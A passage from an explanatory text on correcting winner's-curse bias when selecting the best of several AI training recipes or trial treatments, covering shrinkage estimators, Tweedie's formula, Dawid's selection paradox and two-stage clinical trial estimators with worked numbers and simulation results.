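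For eight recipes with a true spread of 2 points and a σ of 2.29, the naive estimate of the winner's true score has a mean squared error of 9.4, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.1 points. Lindley's estimate reduces the mean squared error to 4.6 and the typical error to 2.1 points. A developer who knew μ and τ could reduce them further, to 2.3 and 1.5 points respectively.

People often justify shrinkage with a better-known result, the James–Stein theorem of 1961. The version that shrinks toward the mean also requires four or more candidates with normal errors, but it makes no assumption about where the true scores come from. For any fixed set of true scores, even if the candidates are unrelated, shrinkage has a lower expected squared error, summed over all the candidates, than the observed scores do. The estimate for one candidate can still be much worse, though, and that candidate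 could be the winner. Hwang's result does cover the winner, but it assumes a common normal prior for the true scores and averages over it.

Efron and Hastie illustrate the theorem with the batting averages of 18 baseball players in 1970. They estimated each player's average for the rest of the season from his first 90 attempts, half of which they had simulated. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 0.0425 to 0.0218. The leader had hit .345 in those attempts, and shrinkage lowered his estimate to .283. He went on to hit .298, so the shrunken estimate was too low but much closer than his early average.

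Efron and Hastie also calculate how much error is added when the prior has to be estimated from the scores. If w is the fraction of each deviation that the ideal estimate keeps, the total expected squared error over K candidates is σ²Kw when the prior is known and σ²(Kw + 3(1 − w)) when it is estimated. The added error is never more than 3σ², however many candidates there are, so it is a substantial part of the total with eight recipes and a negligible part with several hundred. Efron accordingly writes that empirical Bayes needs large numbers of parallel problems to be effective.

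### When the true scores are not normal

A normal prior implies that most candidates differ a little and that very large differences are rare, but the candidates in a pilot may not follow this pattern. For example, nine recipes in ten might have no effect and a true score of 70%, while one in ten has a true score of 76%. With σ at 2.29, a recipe that scores 74.5% then has a posterior mean of 72.3%. A normal prior with the same mean and variance gives 72.1%, so the wrong shape makes little difference. But for a recipe that scores 78%, the correct posterior mean is 75.8% and the normal prior gives 73.4%. The shape of the prior can matter more at higher scores, which affects estimates for the winner because it has the highest score in the pilot.

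Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean for a prior of any shape:

E[θ | X] = X + σ² × (slope of log f at X)

Here f is the density of the observed scores, which reflect both real differences and noise. The formula follows from writing f(x) as the average, over the prior, of a normal density centered on θ. The derivative of that normal density with respect to x is the density times (θ − x)/σ². Averaging over the prior and dividing by f(x) gives f′(x)/f(x) = (E[θ | x] − x)/σ², where the left side is the slope of log f. If the prior is normal, the slope is −(x − μ)/(σ² + τ²), and the formula reduces to the posterior mean derived above.

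Toward the upper end of the scores, f falls, so the formula lowers the winner's score. Where f falls steeply, there are many more candidates slightly below the winner's score than slightly above it, so the winner is more likely to have had a lucky error. If the tail of the prior declines exponentially, the slope of log f is nearly constant there, and the formula lowers every high score by about the same number of points.

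Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) proposes Tweedie's formula as a correction for the largest of many estimates and traces it to a 1956 paper by Robbins. The formula requires an estimate of f, the density from which the observed scores are drawn, but not of the prior. In genetics, where researchers test very many variants at once, *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method that estimates log f by first sorting the test statistics into bins of equal width.

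Efron and Hastie apply the formula to a prostate study with 6,033 genes. The largest difference between patients and controls was 5.29 standard errors, and the formula reduced it to 4.03. A normal prior would have reduced it to about 1.2, because it shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, and that proportion would have been large since most of the genes showed no real effect. They also simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 estimates each, with true effects drawn from an exponential distribution. The 20 largest estimates in each dataset were about one standard error too high on average. After the correction, their errors centered on zero and were no more variable than before.

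Such results depend on having enough candidates to estimate the slope of f near the winner, where candidates are scarcest. Eight scores are too few. If a smooth curve were fitted to them, its slope at 74.5 would depend mostly on which curve was chosen. A search over several thousand prompts might have enough scores, if the errors in individual prompts' scores are close to normal. For a small pilot, assuming a normal prior is probably the best one can do, though the data will hardly have tested that assumption.

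### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the candidates have the same σ, Lindley's estimator moves each score toward the same average by the same proportion. The order stays the same, as in the table above, except that at full shrinkage all the scores tie. The developer picks the same winner, so the reported gain changes but regret does not.

When the standard errors differ, shrinkage keeps a different fraction of each candidate's deviation from μ, which for candidate k is τ²/(τ² + σ_k²). Suppose μ is 70 and τ is 2. Recipe A scores 74.5% on 100 questions, and recipe B scores 73% on 1,600. A's error variance is about 21, so it keeps 16% of its deviation and its estimate is 70.7. B's error variance is about 1.3, so it keeps 75% and its estimate is 72.3, which puts it ahead of A.

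Unequal errors are common. A developer may drop weak candidates early and test the strong ones on more questions, or combine results from tests of different lengths. Berman and colleagues therefore shrink first and choose the winner afterward. If the prior is right, picking the highest posterior mean gives the highest expected true score of any rule. But A's true score is still much less certain than B's, with a posterior standard error of 1.8 points against 1.0, so a developer with questions left over might reasonably use them on A before discarding it.

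The true spread, τ², is also harder to estimate when the errors differ. Walters's formula subtracts each candidate's error variance from its squared deviation and averages the results. Very noisy candidates add a lot of variation to that average, so a few short tests can make the estimate unreliable even if the other tests were long.

### Which candidates belong in the group

Shrinking a recipe's score toward the average of seven others makes sense only if the others are informative about it. The usual assumption is *exchangeability*, which Mudd and colleagues define as a joint prior distribution of the effects that does not depend on their order. This means that a developer who has not yet seen the scores should have no reason to expect any one recipe to do better than another. The recipes can differ in quality, but they should be plausible draws from one population.

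Eight mixtures of the same data sources might qualify as a group. Seven mixtures and a recipe that had won three earlier pilots would not, because the developer had good reason to expect more from that recipe. The baseline usually doesn't belong in the group either. Berman and colleagues describe companies that test new variations, most of which will probably bring no improvement, against a default they have already optimized. Including such a default would mix a carefully selected version with untested ones.

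A single unusual candidate can remove almost all of the correction. Suppose that a ninth recipe joins the eight above, and that its training run fails and scores 40%. The mean drops to 66.7, and the sum of squares rises from 66.5 to 866.5. The shrinkage factor falls to 0.04, and the winner's estimate rises from 72.7 to 74.2. The developer can leave out the ninth recipe because its training failed, a reason that doesn't depend on its score. Removing recipes just because they scored badly would make the group look more uniform than it is and shrink the winner's estimate too much.

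If one candidate really is far better than the others, shrinkage lowers its score too much. Suppose seven recipes have a true score of 70% and one has 78%, with σ still at 2.29. The best recipe wins about 97% of the time, and the winner's score is inflated by only about 0.3 points, but Lindley's estimator lowers the winner's score by about 2 points on average. The overcorrection is smaller for a very large lead. With a 20-point lead, the reduction is about 1.2 points, because the large sum of squares makes the shrinkage factor small. This overcorrection is consistent with Hwang's result, which averages over sets of true scores from a normal distribution, where such a lead would be rare.

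Roberto Clemente is a standout of this kind in the baseball data. He hit .333 in the early attempts, shrinkage reduced his estimate to .279, and he then hit .346. Efron and Hastie simulated the early attempts 1,000 times, using each player's later average as the truth. Shrinkage had a larger typical error than the observed average for four of the 18 players, the two best and the two worst. For Clemente, shrinkage raised the typical error from .049 to .077. A baseball fan would have known that he had led the league over the previous several years and would not have pooled him with 17 ordinary hitters.

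Developers often have such knowledge too, and they can use it before looking at the scores. If they expect recipes with more computer code to do better on a programming test, they can fit a line relating score to the share of code and shrink each recipe toward the line instead of toward the overall mean. Efron and Hastie suggest the same approach for players of different ages. The ranking can then change even when all the standard errors are equal, because two recipes with similar scores may move toward different values. But with only eight recipes, the line itself is uncertain, and a developer who tries several lines may again choose one that looks good by luck.

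Another precaution is to limit how far shrinkage can move any estimate. The *limited translation* estimator of Efron and Morris does this, commonly with a limit of one standard error. This limit reduced Clemente's typical error from .077 to .056 while keeping most of the benefit for the other players. In the eight-recipe example, it would not change Lindley's estimate, which moves the winner by 1.8 points, within the limit of 2.3. The moment estimate moves the winner by 2.5 points, so the limit would raise the winner's estimated score from 72.0 to 72.2. Bowden and colleagues found that the limit improved one of their trial estimators only when there were more than ten treatments.

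## Whether a Bayesian estimate needs a further correction

With μ at 70, τ at 2 and σ at 2.29, a recipe that scores 74.5% has a posterior mean of 71.9%. The estimate is the same whether the developer chose the recipe before the pilot or picked it because it beat 799 others. This looks like an error to anyone used to correcting for multiple comparisons, and statisticians have argued about it for decades.

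### Dawid's selection paradox

The statistician Philip Dawid set out the case for making no correction in a 1994 paper, *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference*. His argument starts from what a posterior is, namely the distribution of a true score given all the data. In a pilot, the data are the scores of all the candidates. Anyone who has those scores can see which is the highest, so the fact that recipe 3 won is already in the data, and conditioning on it a second time changes nothing:

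p(θ₃ | X₁, …, X_K, recipe 3 won) = p(θ₃ | X₁, …, X_K)

The posterior for recipe 3 is therefore the same whether the developer chose it in advance or because of its score. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, quote Dawid's conclusion that "no further adjustment for selection is required".

Frequentist statisticians judge an estimator by how it would perform over many repetitions of the study with the true values held fixed. By that standard, the winner's observed score is too high on average. The paradox is that some Bayesian analyses still give almost exactly that score as their estimate, and Dawid's argument seems to justify them.

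Shrinkage removes a fixed fraction of the winner's lead, so the reduction grows with the lead as the developer tries more recipes. If the prior is right, the average reduction equals the inflation for any number of recipes, which removes part of the case for a further correction.

The example of 800 recipes is also strange because, under the assumed prior, the best recipe should score about 80%, and a best score of 74.5% would be almost impossible. A sensible developer would suspect that the recipes average less than 70%, but the formula treats the 70% average as known.

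### Senn's ten treatments

Senn, in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), illustrated the argument with 1,000 simulated experiments on ten drugs each. The drugs' true effects came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in each observed effect had variance 4. Senn kept one drug from each experiment, choosing it at random in half of the experiments and taking the one with the highest observed effect in the other half. He then fitted a line for each group to predict true effects from observed ones.

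In theory both lines have a slope of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the simulation gave 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher observed effects, averaging about 3.4, while their true effects averaged about 0.7. But a drug with an observed effect of 3 had an expected true effect of 0.6 in either group.

Senn explains that this prior assumes the analyst already knows the mean and variance of the whole population of drugs, and that each drug is an independent draw from it. The other nine drugs are only a small sample from that known population, so their results are irrelevant to the estimate for the winner.

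In the later blog post *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) drew 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 true effects from a normal prior and compared each sample with the prior's curve. Even 1,000 draws matched it only fairly well. Someone who specifies the prior exactly therefore claims to know more than they would learn by measuring a thousand treatments without error, and few developers know that much about their data recipes.

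### When the candidates share an uncertain average

Senn's alternative is a *hierarchical* model, in which the group average has its own prior. Chemists often test a family of similar compounds, and some families are better than others. Suppose the family's average effect φ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 − γ², and each compound's true effect is normal with mean φ and variance γ². Each compound's total prior variance is still 1, so γ² is the share that lies within a family. Someone who tests a single compound gets the same estimate as before.

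With several compounds, each result is evidence about φ and so about the other compounds. If there are p compounds, the winner's result is x and the others average x̄, the posterior mean of the winner's true effect is

[(p − 1)(1 − γ²)(x̄σ² + xγ²) + x(σ² + γ²)] / {[(p − 1)(1 − γ²) + 1 + σ²](σ² + γ²)}

In Senn's numerical example, the noise variance is 1/2, the winner's result is 3 and the other results average 1. Without the family level, the estimate is 3/(1 + 1/2) = 2. The table shows the estimates from his formula for different values of γ².

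| Share of prior variance within the family (γ²) | 2 compounds | 5 compounds | 100 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All the rows express the same prior opinion about a single compound, yet with 100 compounds the estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.2. The other compounds show that the family average is close to 1, so the winner shrinks toward 1 rather than 0, which raises the estimate. But compounds within a family differ less than compounds in general, so the winner loses more of its lead, which lowers the estimate. At γ² = 0.75, it keeps 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 60% of its 2-point lead over the family, for an estimate of about 2.2. At γ² = 0.5, it keeps half, and the two effects cancel.

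Dawid's equation still holds with a hierarchy, because the formula for the estimate is the same whether or not x is the highest result. But the hierarchy makes the estimate depend on the number of candidates and their average, as most people feel it should.

The need for a further correction also depends on how much of the data the analyst has. Senn repeated his simulation with half of the prior variance within families, and the lines for random drugs and winners no longer coincided. Each line uses only one result per experiment. An analyst who knows only that a drug scored 3 and beat nine others can infer that the other nine scored below 3, which suggests a weaker family. Readers of a paper that reports only the best configuration are in the same position.

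Lindley's estimator shrinks toward the candidates' own average, so it avoids a problem that troubled Senn. A single experiment contains almost no evidence about how much families differ from one another. A developer with records of earlier pilots could estimate that variation and use it, but one with a single pilot would have to rely on opinion for it.

### Right on average over what?

Whether shrinkage "corrects" the winner's score depends on which average one has in mind. Senn (2008), in *Transposed Conditionals, Shrinkage, and Direct and Indirect Unbiasedness*, distinguishes two properties. An estimator is *directly* unbiased if its estimates average θ whenever the true score is θ. It is *inversely* unbiased if the true scores average m among all the cases in which the estimate is m:

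direct: E[estimate | θ] = θ

inverse: E[θ | estimate = m] = m

The observed score of a configuration chosen before the pilot runs is directly unbiased, meaning that it would average to the configuration's true score if the runs were repeated many times. The posterior mean under the right prior is inversely unbiased, meaning that configurations with the same posterior mean have true scores that average to that value. An estimate can have one of these properties without the other.

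Senn simulated 100,000 trials with true effects of mean 0 and variance 1. Each trial began with five units of data, each with noise variance 1, and stopped if the result was significantly positive. Otherwise it collected ten more units. About a quarter of the trials stopped early. Their observed effects averaged 1.38 and their true effects 1.16. Multiplying each observed effect by 5/6, the shrinkage factor for five units, gave an average of 1.15. In the trials that continued, the shrunken estimates and the true effects both averaged −0.39. García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, give the general result that the posterior mean is right on average under any selection rule if the true values are drawn from the prior.

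For a fixed set of true scores, the Bayesian estimate can be too high or too low on average. With μ = 70 and τ = 2, a recipe whose true score is 74% gets an average estimate of 71.7% across repeated pilots. If all eight recipes have a true score of 70%, the winner's estimate is 1.4 points too high on average. These errors cancel only across the many sets of recipes that the prior describes.

Intervals have the same weakness. Rasines and Young consider a researcher who reports only positive results. The true value is drawn from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement noise has variance 0.2. Across all reported cases, 90% of the Bayesian 90% intervals contain the true value. But if the true value is −0.5, about 13% of results are positive and only about 57% of the reported intervals contain the true value, and if it is −1, none of them do.

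A developer who runs similar pilots every month can probably accept errors that cancel over time. But someone who needs an unbiased estimate for these particular candidates needs a different method, such as the conditionally unbiased estimators that clinical trial statisticians build from second-stage data.

### Flat and overoptimistic priors

A *flat prior* treats all true scores as equally likely, and analysts often choose one to keep their opinions out of the result. It makes τ infinite in the shrinkage formula, so a winner at 74.5% keeps its whole lead. Rasines and Young argue that this prior is far from neutral when there is selection. In a pilot, it implies that the true scores are probably so far apart that noise could not change the winner, which would leave no inflation to correct.

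Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, tested how selection affects Bayesian intervals by simulating 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero. With a flat prior, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.1% of all the effects, but for only 65.4% of the 932 selected by a significance test. With the prior that generated the effects, the intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of those 932.

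A prior can also be too wide. Suppose the true spread among eight recipes is 2 points but the developer believes it is 6. For a recipe named in advance, this adds no bias on average, since its score is as likely to be below the group mean as above it. For the winner, shrinkage removes only about half a point of the 2.5 points of inflation. A prior mean that is too high raises every estimate. If the developer assumes an average of 73% when it is really 70%, the estimates all rise by 1.7 points.

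Dawid wrote in a comment on Senn's 2013 post that sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated" when the analyst selects what to estimate after seeing the data. García Rasines presents empirical Bayes as a natural response, but an estimate of τ from eight recipes is so uncertain that much of this sensitivity remains.

### Results that never reach the analyst

Dawid's argument applies only when the analysis uses all the data, and a developer may have thrown some away. Senn gives the example of 200 measurements of one treatment, split at random into ten samples of 20, with only the highest sample mean reported. A Bayesian has to account for this selection. The equivalent in AI development is to train one recipe with ten random seeds and report only the best run. All ten runs are evidence about the recipe's true score, and the nine unreported runs all scored lower.

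*On statistical inference under selection bias* (Mandel and Rinott, 2007) shows how much the effect of selection can depend on whether each experiment has its own true rate. In its example, scientists consult a statistician only when an experiment produces at most one "success", such as an adverse reaction to a drug. Suppose one of 20 patients reacts, and the prior treats all reaction rates as equally likely. If each experiment tests a different dose with its own independent rate, the selection makes no difference, and the 95% interval for the rate runs from 1% to 24%. But if scientists repeat the experiment at one dose until they see at most one reaction, the interval runs from 6% to 98%, because even a dangerous dose will produce such a result if they try often enough.

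Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, makes the case for building the selection into the analysis. He starts from the joint distribution of data and true values among the selected cases only, which changes the likelihood. Rasines and Young write the resulting posterior as

p(θ | y) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(y | θ) / P(selected | θ)

Dividing by the probability of selection gives more weight to true values that would rarely have produced a reportable result. Harville notes that one can also read this as a change to the prior. He values the approach because its conclusions apply specifically to settings with the same kind of selection.

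Yekutieli applies a similar adjustment to the choice of a winner. Two compounds score 0 and 2, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4. The ordinary posterior mean for the winner is 0.4, and the adjusted one is 0.164. He prefers the adjustment because each compound's effect is a fixed constant. But the lower figure applies to a procedure in which someone keeps retesting the same two compounds until the second one wins, so it would suit a developer who reran a pilot until a favorite recipe came out on top. The ordinary posterior seems the better choice when the developer tests each recipe once and accepts whichever wins.

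Rasines and Young recommend the adjusted posterior as a precaution, since it is often unclear which procedure applies. But the adjustment can overcorrect badly. In one of Yekutieli's examples, an effect measured at 3.40 just passes a cutoff of 3.11. Adjusting for a one-sided cutoff with a flat prior gives an estimate of −2.87 and a 95% interval from −15.4 to 3.9. Rasines and Young prove that a flat prior always overcorrects in this situation, and they propose other priors that give less weight to values with little chance of selection.

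### A stopping rule as evidence

Many Bayesians also hold that it makes no difference whether a trial could have stopped early. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, dispute this with an example of two investigators. Investigator A planned to take ten measurements. Investigator B would have stopped after five if their average had exceeded 1. The first five average 0.77, so B continues, and both investigators get the same ten measurements, with an average of 0.88. A frequentist correction raises B's estimate to 1.2, because when a study continues after such a check, its early measurements tend to be low by chance. The standard Bayesian analysis gives both investigators 0.89.

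Kristensen and Parner then also put a prior on the stopping threshold, in which larger true effects go with higher thresholds. A's estimate stays at 0.89, but B's rises to 1.62 because B continued, which suggests a high threshold and therefore a large effect. If the threshold and the effect are independent in the prior, the two investigators agree again. Kristensen and Parner conclude that interim looks leave Bayesian estimates unaffected only under that assumption.

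This is a fair warning about priors, but the calculation averages over possible thresholds even though B knows that the threshold was 1. Once B includes that number, the first five measurements determine the decision to continue, so the decision adds no information. The choice of threshold may still be informative. Similarly, a developer who tests recipes until one reaches 75% needs no separate correction for stopping there if the analysis includes every score. But if the developer set that target from experience with similar recipes, the prior for μ should reflect that experience too.

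## How the estimators perform in two-stage trials

When a company tests the winning arm again on new patients, the second result has no influence on which arm was chosen. An estimate that uses this result can be unbiased for the treatments actually in the trial, whatever their true effects, while a posterior mean is not guaranteed to be. But the second result is imprecise on its own, so statisticians have looked for ways to combine it with the inflated first-stage result.

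### Five estimates from one trial

Suppose a company gives each of six doses to 100 patients, and 62%, 58%, 55%, 51%, 47% and 45% of them respond. It keeps only the best dose and gives it to another 100 patients, of whom 54% respond. Each of these rates has a standard error of about 5 points. (The control group continues whatever its results are, so its ordinary average is unbiased. The difficulty is all in the winner's response rate.)

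Call the winner's stage 1 result X_s and its stage 2 result Y_s, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂². The naive estimate pools them, with more weight on the more precise one:

M = wX_s + (1 − w)Y_s, where w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here w is one half and M is 58%. Since only X_s is inflated, the bias of M is w times the stage 1 inflation. If all K arms are equally good, the bias is κ_K√f standard errors of M, where κ_K is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws and f is the share of the winner's data that the company had when it chose. For six arms κ is 1.27, so in this trial the bias would be 0.9 standard errors, or 3.2 points. It would be 1.13 standard errors if the company had chosen after 80% of the winner's data, and 0.57 if it had chosen after 20%.

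The simplest remedy is to report the 54% from stage 2 and ignore stage 1. This estimate is unbiased, but it discards the data from half of the winner's patients, and its standard error is 5 points, compared with 3.5 for the pooled mean.

Cohen and Sackrowitz found a better unbiased estimate in 1989. *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean* (Bowden and Glimm, 2013) explains the general method, which is to take an unbiased estimate based on part of the data and average it over all the datasets that would give the same summary statistics. The average is still unbiased and varies less than the original estimate.

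In the example, many pairs of results would have given a pooled mean of 58%, such as 62% and 54%, or 60% and 56%. If there had been no selection, the stage 2 results in these pairs would follow a normal curve centered on 58% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. But the winner had to beat the runner-up, which scored 58%. A stage 1 result above 58% goes with a stage 2 result below 58%, so only the lower half of the curve is possible. The average of that half is 55.2%, and this is the Cohen–Sackrowitz estimate. In general it is

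M − d × φ(z)/Φ(z)

with d = σ₂²/√(σ₁² + σ₂²) and z = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)(M − X_r)/σ₁²

where X_r is the runner-up's stage 1 result, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a standard normal draw below z. The correction depends heavily on how close the runner-up came. If it had scored 48%, the estimate would be less than a tenth of a point below the pooled mean.

Trial statisticians call this the uniformly minimum variance conditionally unbiased estimator. "Conditionally unbiased" means that it is right on average among the trials in which this arm won. "Minimum variance" means that no other estimator with this property is more precise.

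### Shrinking before or after pooling

Carreras and Brannath apply Lindley's estimator to the stage 1 results and then average the outcome with the stage 2 result:

w[X̄ + (1 − C)(X_s − X̄)] + (1 − w)Y_s

The six doses average 53%, and their squared deviations add up to 214, so the shrinkage factor C is 3 × 25/214 = 0.35. The winner's stage 1 result shrinks from 62% to 58.8%, and averaging that with 54% gives 56.4%. If the arms' true means come from a common normal distribution, this estimator's mean squared error is no larger than the naive estimator's, by an extension of Hwang's result.

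The stage 2 result goes into this formula without any shrinkage, which wastes information. If the six doses are in fact equally good, the 500 patients on the losing doses reveal a lot about the winner's response rate, but they can only reduce the noise in the half of the estimate that comes from stage 1. Bowden and colleagues therefore pool the winner's two results first and shrink afterward. If μ and τ were known, the best estimate would be the ordinary posterior mean

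μ + (M − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ_M²)

where σ_M² = σ₁²σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²) is the variance of M. The complication is that the winner now has a smaller error variance than the other arms, 12.5 against 25 in the example, whereas Lindley's factor assumes equal variances.

Bowden and colleagues tried several ways around this, most of them borrowed from meta-analysis, where the studies also differ in precision. One estimates τ² and computes a shrinkage factor from it that matches Lindley's when the variances are equal. A cruder "plug-in" version puts estimates of μ and τ² straight into the formula above. A third avoids estimating τ² by assuming that each arm's true mean has a prior variance proportional to its error variance. Under this *proportional prior* a single factor serves for all the arms:

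C = (K − 3)/Q, where Q is the sum of (estimate − μ̂)²/variance over the arms

Here μ̂ is the precision-weighted mean of the arms' estimates. For the six doses, μ̂ is 53.1%, Q is 7.3 and C is 0.41, so the winner's estimate is 56.0%.

| Estimator | Winner's estimated response rate |
|---|---|
| Naive pooled mean | 58.0% |
| Carreras–Brannath | 56.4% |
| Proportional prior | 56.0% |
| Cohen–Sackrowitz | 55.2% |
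| Stage 2 alone | 54.0% |

The proportional prior is an odd assumption because nobody could have written it down before stage 1. The winner's error variance is smaller only because it won, and with two equal stages, its prior variance halves at selection. Bowden and colleagues concede that this breaks the usual Bayesian rule that a prior stays fixed. They point out that applying Lindley's estimator to results divided by their standard errors gives the same formula, so one can use it without believing the prior. But unlike Carreras and Brannath, they have no proof that their estimator always improves on the naive estimate.

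### Six arms, simulated 50,000 times

Bowden and colleagues compared the estimators in simulated trials with six arms. They ran 50,000 trials for each of 16 cases, which paired four patterns of true means with four combinations of precision in the two stages. The table covers the cases with equally precise stages. Each cell gives the bias and then the root mean squared error, both in standard errors of the pooled mean. In the first column, "errors" means standard errors of a single stage.

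| True means of the six arms | Naive | Cohen–Sackrowitz | Carreras–Brannath | Proportional prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.89, 1.23 | 0, 1.27 | 0.35, 0.92 | 0.35, 0.79 |
| One arm better by 1 error | 0.78, 1.19 | 0, 1.24 | 0.25, 0.94 | 0.21, 0.88 |
| One arm better by 1.5 errors | 0.64, 1.14 | 0, 1.21 | 0.11, 0.98 | 0.05, 0.98 |
| Normal, with a spread of 1 error | 0.63, 1.12 | 0, 1.21 | 0.19, 0.97 | 0.11, 0.95 |

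The naive estimate's bias is largest when all arms are equal, as Carreras and Brannath proved. In that case their estimator removes about 60% of the bias and lowers the mean squared error by 44%. The Cohen–Sackrowitz estimate removes all of the bias, but its mean squared error is slightly higher than the naive estimate's. It is still clearly more accurate than using stage 2 data alone, which would give a root mean squared error of 1.41 in every row.

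These patterns suit shrinkage, because even the best arm is not far from the others. Bowden and colleagues also varied the lead of a single better arm from zero to five standard errors. All the shrinkage estimators had a lower mean squared error than the naive one for leads up to about 2.2 standard errors. Their bias changed from positive to negative at a lead of about 1.5, so at larger leads they underestimated the winner's effect on average. The naive estimator's bias fell toward zero as the lead grew.

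When stage 1 was twice as precise as stage 2 and all six arms were equal, the Carreras–Brannath shrinkage estimator had a mean squared error 59% below the naive estimate's. At the same precision, but with one arm three stage 1 standard errors ahead of the rest, its mean squared error was 24% above the naive estimate's. In that second case, the Cohen–Sackrowitz estimate did no better than shrinkage, and the naive estimate beat every alternative. A company that considers both situations about equally likely would therefore do better to shrink, but a company with good evidence that one arm is far ahead would not.

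The plug-in version was the most erratic, with the lowest mean squared error in 8 of the 16 cases and by far the highest in some others. With only six arms, the estimate of τ² is often zero even when the true means differ, and the plug-in formula then shrinks the winner's estimate all the way to the group average. That works very well if the arms really are equal. The version with the more careful shrinkage factor keeps part of the winner's lead even when its estimate of τ² is zero, and it performed much like the Carreras–Brannath estimator. Bowden and colleagues found the proportional prior the most reliable across all the cases.

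The naive estimate gets worse as the number of arms grows. Bowden and colleagues drew the true means from a normal distribution and raised the number of arms from 5 to 20. Beyond 15 arms, even the Cohen–Sackrowitz estimate had a lower mean squared error than the naive one. Many AI pilots have more than 15 arms, though few trials do.

A company can also drop its weaker arms gradually, such as from five to three and then to one. In Bowden and Glimm's simulations, this raised the chance of choosing the truly best of five or six treatments with the same number of patients, but made little difference with three. Unbiased estimation becomes harder because the winner is selected partly on its second-stage result, which leaves only the final stage free of selection. Bowden and Glimm derive an unbiased estimate that is more precise than the final stage alone, but they could not show that it is the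 most precise one possible. The single-equation shrinkage formulas should be easier to extend, since they contain no term for the selection rule.

### Survival times and a shared control

Many cancer trials measure how long patients live, or how long until their disease gets worse. They usually report a *hazard ratio*, which compares the rate of deaths or other events under the treatment with the rate under the control. A ratio of 0.8 means the rate is 20% lower under the treatment. If all the treatments share one control group, their hazard ratios are correlated.

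Brückner, Titman and Jaki (2017), in *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection*, adapted the shrinkage estimators to this situation and simulated trials with two to six treatments. They selected the best-performing treatment after about 50 events per group and ended each trial after 200 events in that treatment and the control combined. The hazard ratios were either all 1, spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, or 0.6 for one treatment and 1 for the rest.

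The naive bias could matter even with four treatments, although Brückner and colleagues concluded that it was small unless there were six or more. At these event counts, the inflation formula implies that the best of four useless treatments would appear to lower the event rate by about 7% on average, and the best of six by about 9%. A 7% reduction in deaths would matter if it were real, and there is no sharp threshold at six.

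A shared control group lowers the bias for a given standard error, because its random error, like that of shared test items, doesn't affect which treatment wins. Brückner and colleagues varied the share of patients in the control group so that the correlation between treatments ran from 1/4 to 3/4. The bias was smallest at the highest correlation, where the control group was smallest. But a small control group makes every comparison with it noisier, and the mean squared error was lowest when all the groups were the same size.

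Shrinkage again worked best when the treatments were equal, reducing both bias and mean squared error. When only one treatment worked, the naive estimate was practically unbiased and had less bias and lower mean squared error than every correction. Of the two shrinkage methods Brückner and colleagues tested, the one that shrinks less takes its shrinkage factor from a standard test of whether the treatments differ. It stayed close to the naive estimate even when only one treatment worked. They recommend this method unless there is reason to expect large differences between the treatments.

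They also tested a method by Stallard and Todd that estimates the selection bias, subtracts it, recalculates the bias at the corrected values and repeats until the estimates converge. This method had the highest mean squared error overall. With two treatments, its estimates failed to converge in up to 20% of simulated trials.

Brückner and colleagues then applied the methods to FOCUS, a trial of five chemotherapy strategies in 2,135 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, using data from the published survival curves. FOCUS had continued every arm to the end, so they could simulate a selection halfway through and check it against the full results. At this hypothetical interim analysis, the best strategy had a hazard ratio of 0.79 against the control. The two shrinkage methods changed this to 0.84 and 0.83, and the naive ratio at the end of the trial was 0.84. The Stallard–Todd method gave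 0.96 for the same strategy and 0.72 for one that had ranked below it at that point. The close agreement for shrinkage is encouraging but weak evidence, because this is a single trial and the final ratio includes the interim data.

### Discounting phase 2 results before phase 3

A company often has to decide whether to run phase 3 before it has any second-stage data. Even if it tested only one dose in phase 2, there is still selection, because drugs with weak phase 2 results go no further. Zhan (2024), in *A class of computational methods to reduce selection bias*, notes that several retrospective studies have found smaller treatment effects in phase 3 than in earlier trials.

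The natural group to shrink toward is then the company's past drugs, or the industry's. *Selection bias, investment decisions and treatment effect distributions* (Wiklund and Burman, 2021) compares three priors for the true effect of a drug entering phase 2, scaled so that the average effect is 1. Under the *mixture* prior, half of all drugs have no effect and the others average 2. Under the *exponential* prior, small effects are the most common and larger ones are steadily rarer. Under the *log-normal* prior, laboratory work has already eliminated the useless drugs, so nearly all have some effect but few have a large one. In the paper's model, a drug goes on to phase 3 if its phase 2 result is statistically significant. The results for the log-normal prior are as follows.

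| Patients per arm in phase 2 | Share of drugs going on | Their average observed effect | Their average true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 2.52 | 1.42 |
| 50 | 39% | 1.79 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 57% | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 200 | 75% | 1.22 | 1.14 |

As the last column shows, the go or no-go decision raises the average true effect from 1 to between 1.14 and 1.42, much less than the observed effects suggest. The increase is larger under the mixture prior because the decision mostly removes drugs that have no effect. The average true effect then rises to about 2, regardless of trial size.

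Ignoring the inflation leads to a phase 3 trial that is too small. Suppose a company that had 50 patients per arm in phase 2 assumes an effect of 1.79 and sizes phase 3 for a 90% chance of a significant result. If the true effect is 1.33, the chance is only about 67%, and the company would need 1.8 times as many patients to reach 90%.

The exponential prior leads to a very simple correction. Multiplying a prior density proportional to exp(−kθ) by a normal likelihood gives another normal curve with the same variance, but with its mean lower by k times the squared standard error. Since the prior's average is 1/k,

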